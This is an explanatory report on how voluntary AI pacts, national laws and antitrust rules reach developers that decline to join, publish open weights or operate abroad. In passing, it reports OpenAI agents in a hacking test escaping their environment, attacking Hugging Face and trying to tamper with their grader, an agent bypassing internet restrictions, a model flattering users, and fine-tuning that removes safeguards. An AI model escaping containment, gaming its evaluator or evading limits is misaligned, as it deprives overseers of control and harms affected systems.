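# How far company pacts and national laws reach AI developers who decline to join, release open weights or work abroad

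## Which developers a pact or a law can miss

Company pacts and national laws can both hold back the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Companies can agree among themselves to limit what they build or to test it before they release it, but such a pact binds only those who join. A state can impose limits by law and punish the companies that break them. Both aim mainly at frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and both leave some developers outside. A company may decline to sign, work in a country that has no such law, or publish its model for anyone to download. An outsider is any developer that a given pact or law does not constrain in practice.

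Developers outside a pact or law matter because they may gain an advantage over competitors that hold back. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately steering the pace of automated AI development. They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist. They did not agree on which instrument should come first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

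### How a pact binds and how a law binds

A pact applies only to the companies that sign it, because a firm that never signed has no promise to break. If the pact is a contract, the other parties can sue a company that breaks it. If it is only a public pledge, like the White House Accord of September 2026, a company that breaks it risks its reputation with customers, staff and officials. Either way, someone has to detect the breach, so a pact also needs monitoring, for instance by outside auditors. The signatories can try to make staying out less attractive, but competition law limits what rivals may do together.

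A law can bind people without their consent, but the state must have a link to them or their conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of American law on the subject, lists the accepted links. A state may make rules for conduct on its territory, for conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect there, for its own nationals wherever they are, and for certain foreign conduct that threatens its security. For a foreign AI developer, the relevant link is usually the effect on the state's territory. The newer *Restatement (Fourth)*, excerpted in the open casebook library H2O, treats such effects as a basis for jurisdiction that international law recognises.

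In practice, states often apply such rules to anyone who serves their market, wherever the provider is based. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, says in *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* that it supervises more than 100,000 companies, many of them entirely outside the UK, and that anyone who provides an online service to people in Britain must obey British law. The European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, also applies to companies outside the EU that process the personal data of people inside it, especially when they monitor those people's behaviour (Library of Congress, 2024).

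A state can also reach a developer by controlling something the developer needs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in July 2026 for keeping powerful chips from China, partly because this would hamper the training of models "out of reach of US law". Such a control applies to the chip seller, whom the state can punish, rather than to the foreign developer.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

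Lawyers separate a state's power to make a rule for someone (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to make that person obey (jurisdiction to enforce). The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines jurisdiction to enforce as a state's ability to induce or compel compliance with its laws, or to punish noncompliance. A state can have the power to make a rule for a foreign company but almost no means of enforcing it.

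A British fine is harder to collect from a foreign company with no office or property in Britain. If a company with British assets refuses to pay, Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the assets. When there are no British assets, Ofcom first has to find the people and property behind the company, often with help from foreign police and private specialists. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register requires little information. Even after a successful search, the outcome can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment.

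Ofcom has so far collected little of what it has fined providers under the Online Safety Act. Oliver Griffiths (2026), its group director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October that the regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

The American message board 4chan is the best-known refuser. Ofcom fined it £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks, and its lawyer Preston Byrne answered the demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as the British radio station LBC (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reports that a judge in Washington dismissed 4chan's suit against Ofcom in September 2026, but observed that Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British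 judgment in the United States, where 4chan could ask American courts for protection. A month later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, "there will be a point at which we have to accept" that the money is lost. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, took this as surrender, but her statement was conditional, and Byrne himself described enforcement in American courts as something Ofcom had yet to try.

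Clearview AI, an American company that sells police forces face searches of a database of online images, disputes that UK data-protection law applies to it. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal held in 2023 that the law did not apply to the company, and a higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview's appeal came before the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026. The court has to decide whether the company monitors the behaviour of people in the UK and whether its work for foreign police forces takes it outside the law, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million in penalties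 imposed by regulators elsewhere in Europe, as the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) found with an Italian partner.

These cases probably understate what a state could do to a large AI company. Griffiths pointed out that Ofcom's early enforcement fell mainly on small overseas services, and he expected larger firms to be more likely to pay and to hold British assets. An AI laboratory with offices or paying business customers in a country has something to lose there, while one that has neither and gives its model away is in roughly the same position as 4chan.

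### Firms that decline and firms that sell from abroad

A pact or a law can miss four kinds of developer: a domestic firm that declines to join a pact, a foreign firm that sells a hosted service, a developer, in any country, that publishes its model's weights, and a third party that alters published weights.

A pact can only pressure a domestic firm that declines to join. A law can reach the firm easily because its offices, staff and bank accounts are within the courts' jurisdiction. The firm escapes the law only if the legislature defined its scope too narrowly, and legislatures often define scope by training compute.

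Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for typical language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes a "systemic risk", but training the same model on twice as much text would exceed it.

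Regulators like to use training compute because it is easy to measure and because, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains, scaling laws (observed regularities between the size of a training run and the model's performance) make it a rough proxy for capability. But compute is a poor proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should pick out models for closer scrutiny, not settle high-stakes decisions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) addresses another researcher's objection that such thresholds may soon become obsolete. A firm that builds a dangerous model below the threshold also falls outside the rules, even though it is based in the country and breaks none of them.

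A foreign firm with a hosted service keeps its model on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can choose to join a pact, but even if it doesn't, a country can set legal conditions for selling to customers there and give its courts the power to block a service that ignores them. Blocking closes only that country's market, so the firm can keep training models and selling elsewhere. Market controls also don't reach a model that nobody offers for sale, and Amodei thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security ministry.

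Such a firm can also use distillation to draw on the work of the companies that hold back. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that solved 0.76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. Training on questions and bare answers raised the score to 3.43%. Training instead on worked solutions from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised it to between 52% and 55%. Worked solutions helped much less on MATH, a harder set, where the model scored 11.25% after training on questions and answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions.

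A small model can learn a good deal from a stronger model's reasoning, but it gains less on hard problems. The experiment does not show how close a large laboratory could come to the frontier through distillation. Amodei estimated that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not let them match or pass it. His company sells the outputs that distillers copy, so he is not a neutral judge. But even partial copying makes a compute threshold less effective, because a distilled model can be more capable than its training compute would suggest.

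### Developers who publish weights and people who alter them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Publication benefits outside researchers, who can examine the model, and network defenders, who can adapt it without depending on a supplier. It also means that a pact or a law must have most of its effect before the release.

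Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a pact or a law can reach it like any other developer. It can promise the members of a pact to test the model first, and a state with power over it can require the tests. Citing the risk of harmful use, the Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

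Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

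Users can also remove the safeguards. Filters that screen requests or answers run alongside the model, so whoever runs the model can switch them off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can undo them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better because users can't recover knowledge the model never acquired, though they can still supply the missing information when running it.

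A developer that releases a model's weights also can't see how people use the model. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues concede that an open-weight developer can do none of this after release. Their concession is more persuasive because Z.AI publishes weights itself.

Because of this loss of control, third parties can alter published weights. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most users lack the skill or motive to do this. The largest models also need substantial computing power to run or retrain. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors, but that it can spread when a professional team removes a model's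 safeguards and publishes its version, which people with far less skill can then download.

A pact can do almost nothing about that team, which may be anonymous and which no laboratory would think to ask to sign. At most, the websites that host models could agree to take down altered copies. A law can forbid altering the model or using the altered copy to do harm, and courts can punish offenders within their reach. But the offenders have to be found first, and several people in different countries often work on a single model in turn. The original developer may have kept its promises and obeyed the law throughout.

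For any pact or law, we therefore need to ask whom it covered, what happened to the developers it did not cover, and whether it changed their conduct. The last question also applies to those a law covers on paper. The Online Safety Act applied to 4chan, which refused to pay, and to a suicide forum outside the UK, which blocked visitors from Britain but stayed open to the rest of the world. Ofcom announced in July 2026 that the block was the most the Act could achieve.

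## The 2026 pacing proposal and the White House Accord

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy, first published in 2023, lists the safeguards Anthropic expects to have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

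The old promise depended only on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, while the new one also requires Anthropic to have a significant lead, which may rarely happen. Amodei has since said that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a few months is too little to count as a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to pause, and if every laboratory copied the rule, none would have to pause in a close race. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

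In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer recalls dismissing this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

In July, AI employees asked the US government in "Pacing the Frontier" to support tools meant to solve this problem. If the tools worked, each laboratory could check that the others were also holding back, and Anthropic would have less reason to make its promise depend on a lead.

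### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Companies would keep training, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Two things had changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the American law firm Holland & Knight. The agents also tried to tamper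 with the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are capable enough to deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believed even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

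The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outside experts, for example from the testing organisation METR, roughly the same access as employees. They would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

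Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can report a broken promise but can't punish it, and can't enter a company that refuses. Even so, Amodei presented the evaluators as the way to verify any later agreement on pace.

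In the next part of the plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that competition law would make some useful forms of this coordination difficult and that they would need government support.

The last part is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country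 its deterrent. The comparison depends on verifying compliance, which he admitted would be a challenge.

Amodei also conceded that a private pact's main weakness is that companies can decline to join. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he wrote that the best way to pace development is to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". By November he had gone further and set out principles for federal legislation. But the regulation he described in September would target American companies, so it would leave foreign developers to diplomacy and export controls.

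Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company acting alone can still influence others through a "race to the top". Job candidates tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies become more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because the safety practices at the top are still "woefully inadequate".

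### Who endorsed what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the most concrete endorsement, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act, ABC News reported.

Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably within hours. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the three men as endorsing "variations" of the plan. That wording is a useful caution, because agreeing that AI should develop more slowly commits a company to much less than letting evaluators into its offices or accepting a limit on its next training run.

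The Chinese edition of a UA.News analysis, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needs to slow down. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the analysis points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. President Trump also rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese response was hostile. Every step of Amodei's plan after the first needed government involvement, but the two governments that mattered most, those of the US and China, did not want to slow down.

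### What the companies signed

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which lists four layers of controls and audits:

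- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

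Reports differ on how strongly the Accord binds its signatories. The Tribune's syndicated report says the companies are "required" to act, while National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* paraphrases each layer with "should". The clauses that The Tribune quotes for the four layers use neither word. They list actions (implement, empower, partner, designate) and include, near the end, the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a promise, but it is "morally binding", as Trump described it, and not legally binding. National Law Review explains that the Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

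The Accord may be indirectly enforceable against its signatories. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish a laboratory that breaks a public promise. But signing would then expose a firm to a legal risk it could avoid by staying out.

The Accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who audits it and, for now, how. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The outside audits also fall short of what Amodei had proposed, because nothing in the quoted clauses gives the auditor an employee's access to the company.

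The Tribune and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote from the accord's preamble, all four layers and the closing commitment, and none of the quoted passages mentions the pace of development. A company could adopt every control in the accord and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

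The same passages don't mention open weights either. The omission is awkward because Meta and Nvidia have both published open-weight models, and signatories to the Accord promise to monitor their models during deployment, which a developer can't do once people run the model themselves. Either the promise ends when the weights are published, or a signatory that publishes weights can't fully keep it.

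### Who did not sign

Several large American companies sent executives to the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Those attending included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives from Palantir and the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The newspaper gives no reason why these companies didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon would be holdouts only if they were asked to sign and refused.

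Both companies had signed an earlier pledge. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and sharing AI technology from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, with no clear way to hold the companies to account, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Only five of those 15 companies signed in 2026, along with one new signatory, xAI.

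The list is shorter partly because the Accord concerns frontier models, and companies such as Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software built on AI. But it also leaves out American developers such as Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist had wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms of restraint themselves. No European or Chinese developer signed, which leaves out France's Mistral AI and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. The Accord therefore covers the best-known American laboratories but not the foreign competitors they cite as a reason not to slow down.

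### What the signatories did next

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No known safety incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

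Some of the changes Anthropic described go beyond timing. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work can continue. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

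Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", given that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The real loss is probably less than six weeks. UA.News reports that he acknowledged smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of it.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. The company meanwhile continued to sell new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay before 30 November. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, described it as a choice to postpone pretraining "for more than a month".

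The same critic accepts that the prospectus makes the claim more believable, because a company that misleads investors in one takes a legal risk. Securities law thus gives outsiders better reason to believe in the delay than the Accord does. The Accord's outside auditors might one day provide similar assurance, and Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun working with Anthropic.

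OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later wrote that this had come at a "real competitive cost". The pause came after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It can't be an effect of the Accord, because OpenAI hadn't yet signed it.

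On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed common standards for the industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures. According to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that these figures are hard to compare because laboratories calculate perplexity differently. The proposal leaves open the role of government and the consequences for a company that breaks the rules.

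OpenAI added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It had signed the Accord with four of those rivals two months earlier. A pact should give each member some assurance that the others are also holding back, and by OpenAI's account the Accord had not yet done so.

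Google continued to release models. Freedom Bunker, in an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reported that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, and that the company said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September a Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wanted to slow.

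Google could have made these releases without breaking the Accord. It had promised controls and audits, and may have applied them to all four models. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to pace, because companies finish most of a model's training some time before releasing it. Anthropic released two models in the same period. But Anthropic and OpenAI both reported holding back training to their own disadvantage, while Google, whose AI chief had endorsed a version of Amodei's plan, released one frontier model after another. Huang had signed the Accord without accepting the case for slowing down at all. The signatories showed some restraint, but it was uneven, and Anthropic and OpenAI attributed theirs to their own safety work.

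### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Critics on the left and right suspect that the leading companies would profit from the rules they propose. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create an "AI cartel". Established companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation, but new ones often can't, and freely available models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public.

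The critics can also cite Amodei's own statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is what makes restraint possible for a laboratory worried about being overtaken, but it is also roughly what a cartel offers its members. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race would also help the laboratories by making it easier for investors to see a path to profit, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

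The evaluators' independence is another weak point. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Ordinary companies also pay their own auditors, but those auditors are subject to professional rules and legal liability that AI evaluators do not yet face.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disputes the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. He also argues that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically prominent. UA.News contrasts his argument with the accusation by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Tabarrok makes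 a good point about the widely publicized debate, but companies can still shape definitions and exemptions that few voters will read.

Amodei responds that new rules should apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. That would exempt most startups, but he left the exact cutoff for a regulator to decide.

The cartel charge is weaker against a voluntary pact than against a law. A cartel raises its members' profits by restricting supply, and it fails if outsiders can supply the same thing. Anthropic could not stop Google from releasing four models or Chinese developers from publishing theirs, so delaying its own training gave its competitors an advantage. A law could remove that advantage at home by holding every American frontier developer to the same limits, including unwilling firms, as Amodei wanted. But it would also give incumbents protection that a voluntary pact can't.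 A low threshold would burden startups that can't afford the lawyers and auditors Anthropic has, while a high one could leave a capable newcomer exempt.

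## What signatories may lawfully do to a firm that stays out

Members of a company pact have a reason to penalize firms that stay out, because those firms gain ground while members hold back. They can't fine a firm that never signed, but they can refuse to do business with it. Members that control cloud computing, chips or leading models could agree to sell them only to one another. Google, which rents out computing power, and Nvidia, which sells chips, both signed the White House Accord, but the terms that newspapers quoted include no commitment to turn customers away.

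American antitrust law limits how signatories may pressure a firm that stays out. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every agreement "in restraint of trade", but since any contract restrains somebody, courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing, almost always harm competition, so courts treat them as illegal per se, without considering justifications. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, studying the market to decide whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

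Federal agencies and state attorneys general can enforce these rules, but businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A private plaintiff that wins can normally recover three times its losses. A developer that lost its cloud service because it stayed out of a pact could therefore sue the members itself.

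### The dressmakers' boycott

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed women's dresses, and other manufacturers sold cheaper copies. The members had no patents or copyrights on the designs and admitted that existing legislation didn't protect them. They called the copying "style piracy" and set out to stop it themselves.

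The Guild included 176 dress manufacturers, which in 1936 sold more than 60% of American women's garments that wholesaled for $10.75 or more. They refused to supply shops that sold copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off. The Guild listed cooperating shops on white cards and the others, which its members would not supply, on red cards. It sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those who broke the boycott, in one case $1,500. Some textile makers helped by selling cloth only to dress manufacturers that supplied only cooperating shops.

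The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. The Guild argued that it hadn't fixed prices, limited production or lowered quality. Justice Black replied that antitrust law also forbids other conduct. The Guild was powerful enough to shut out firms that didn't follow its rules, and its members had combined to destroy a competing type of business.

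The Guild also wanted to prove that the boycott was reasonable and necessary because copying hurt manufacturers, workers, shops and customers. The FTC had declined to hear much of this evidence, and the Court found no error because the Guild's purpose and power already made the boycott illegal. Even if copying were a civil wrong in every state, the Court added, manufacturers could not combine to suppress it through a boycott that restrained interstate trade. They could take copyists to court or ask Congress for protection.

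The Court objected to the Guild's inspections and audits because the Guild used them to enforce a boycott. It did not condemn inspections or audits in themselves, and an AI pact could use them only to check that its own members keep their promises.

### Safety as a defence

AI companies would argue that they are trying to prevent serious harm, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes this a weak defence. The Society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding, so its members would not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court didn't have to decide.

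Under the rule of reason, the Court explained, judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. Congress can make exceptions, as it did for insurance and farm cooperatives. But cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can cause serious harm, and the Court thought that exceptions for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A greater danger might persuade Congress to make an exception, but judges still could not make one themselves.

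The decision left some room for safety measures. An engineer could decide alone not to quote a price, just as Anthropic could decide alone to delay its next model. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a seller may restrict how its product is marketed if the restriction supports a genuine effort to protect public safety and doesn't harm competition. Two justices thought the majority had gone further than necessary in suggesting that a professional rule could never survive if it reduced competition overall. The government also conceded that the Society remained free to lobby. Signatories of an AI pact can likewise ask Congress to bind a holdout to a duty they may not impose themselves.

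### When a group may exclude someone

The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers belonged to a cooperative that bought goods wholesale. In 1978 they expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its yearly share of the profits, which had been about $10,000. An appeals court held that the expulsion was illegal per se.

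The Supreme Court reversed that decision. A buying cooperative helps small shops compete with large ones, and it needs rules to function, so expelling a member doesn't necessarily harm competition. The missing hearing didn't matter either, because antitrust law doesn't require one. The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason.

The Court also described the boycotts that earlier courts had condemned without further inquiry. Typically, a group had cut a competitor off from a supply, facility or market it needed. The group was often dominant in its market and had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more competitive. A boycott need not have all these features to be illegal per se, but a firm that challenges its expulsion from a buying cooperative must at least show that the group has market power or "unique access to a business element necessary for effective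 competition". In a footnote, the Court added that a group may also break the law by giving an outsider worse terms, if these put it at a severe disadvantage.

### Three clauses a pact might contain

If the members agreed to slow their own training, a holdout would be unlikely to sue because it would gain ground, but the members' customers would have to wait longer for better models. An agreement among competitors to restrict output is ordinarily illegal per se. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar work. He sees considerable legal risk if the developers sign a contract to do this, and little if each decides for itself. Using a shared independent auditor might improve their case, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's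 output.

Holland & Knight note that the wording of the agreement matters. A court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research and set their own development timelines, but such a pact would contain no promise to slow down. Courts do sometimes apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar arrangements, or where a product couldn't exist without some cooperation. Even then, the members of a slowdown pact would have to show that it helped competition. They might argue that customers won't buy advanced models unless they trust the whole industry, but that would be difficult to argue while the same customers were buying each new model.

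If the members refused cloud service to developers that hadn't signed, their pact would be much closer to the Guild's boycott, especially if Nvidia also promised to sell chips only to cloud providers that turned away non-signatories, as the textile makers had done with cloth. Developers need a great deal of computing power to train a frontier model, and a court would be more likely to condemn the refusal without further inquiry if they had few other suppliers. If Google were the only cloud provider in the pact, a holdout could turn to Microsoft or Amazon, neither of which signed the Accord. If all three refused, or Nvidia did, it might have no other supplier. The members would struggle to explain how the refusal made the market more competitive, and after *Professional Engineers* they couldn't justify it by public safety alone.

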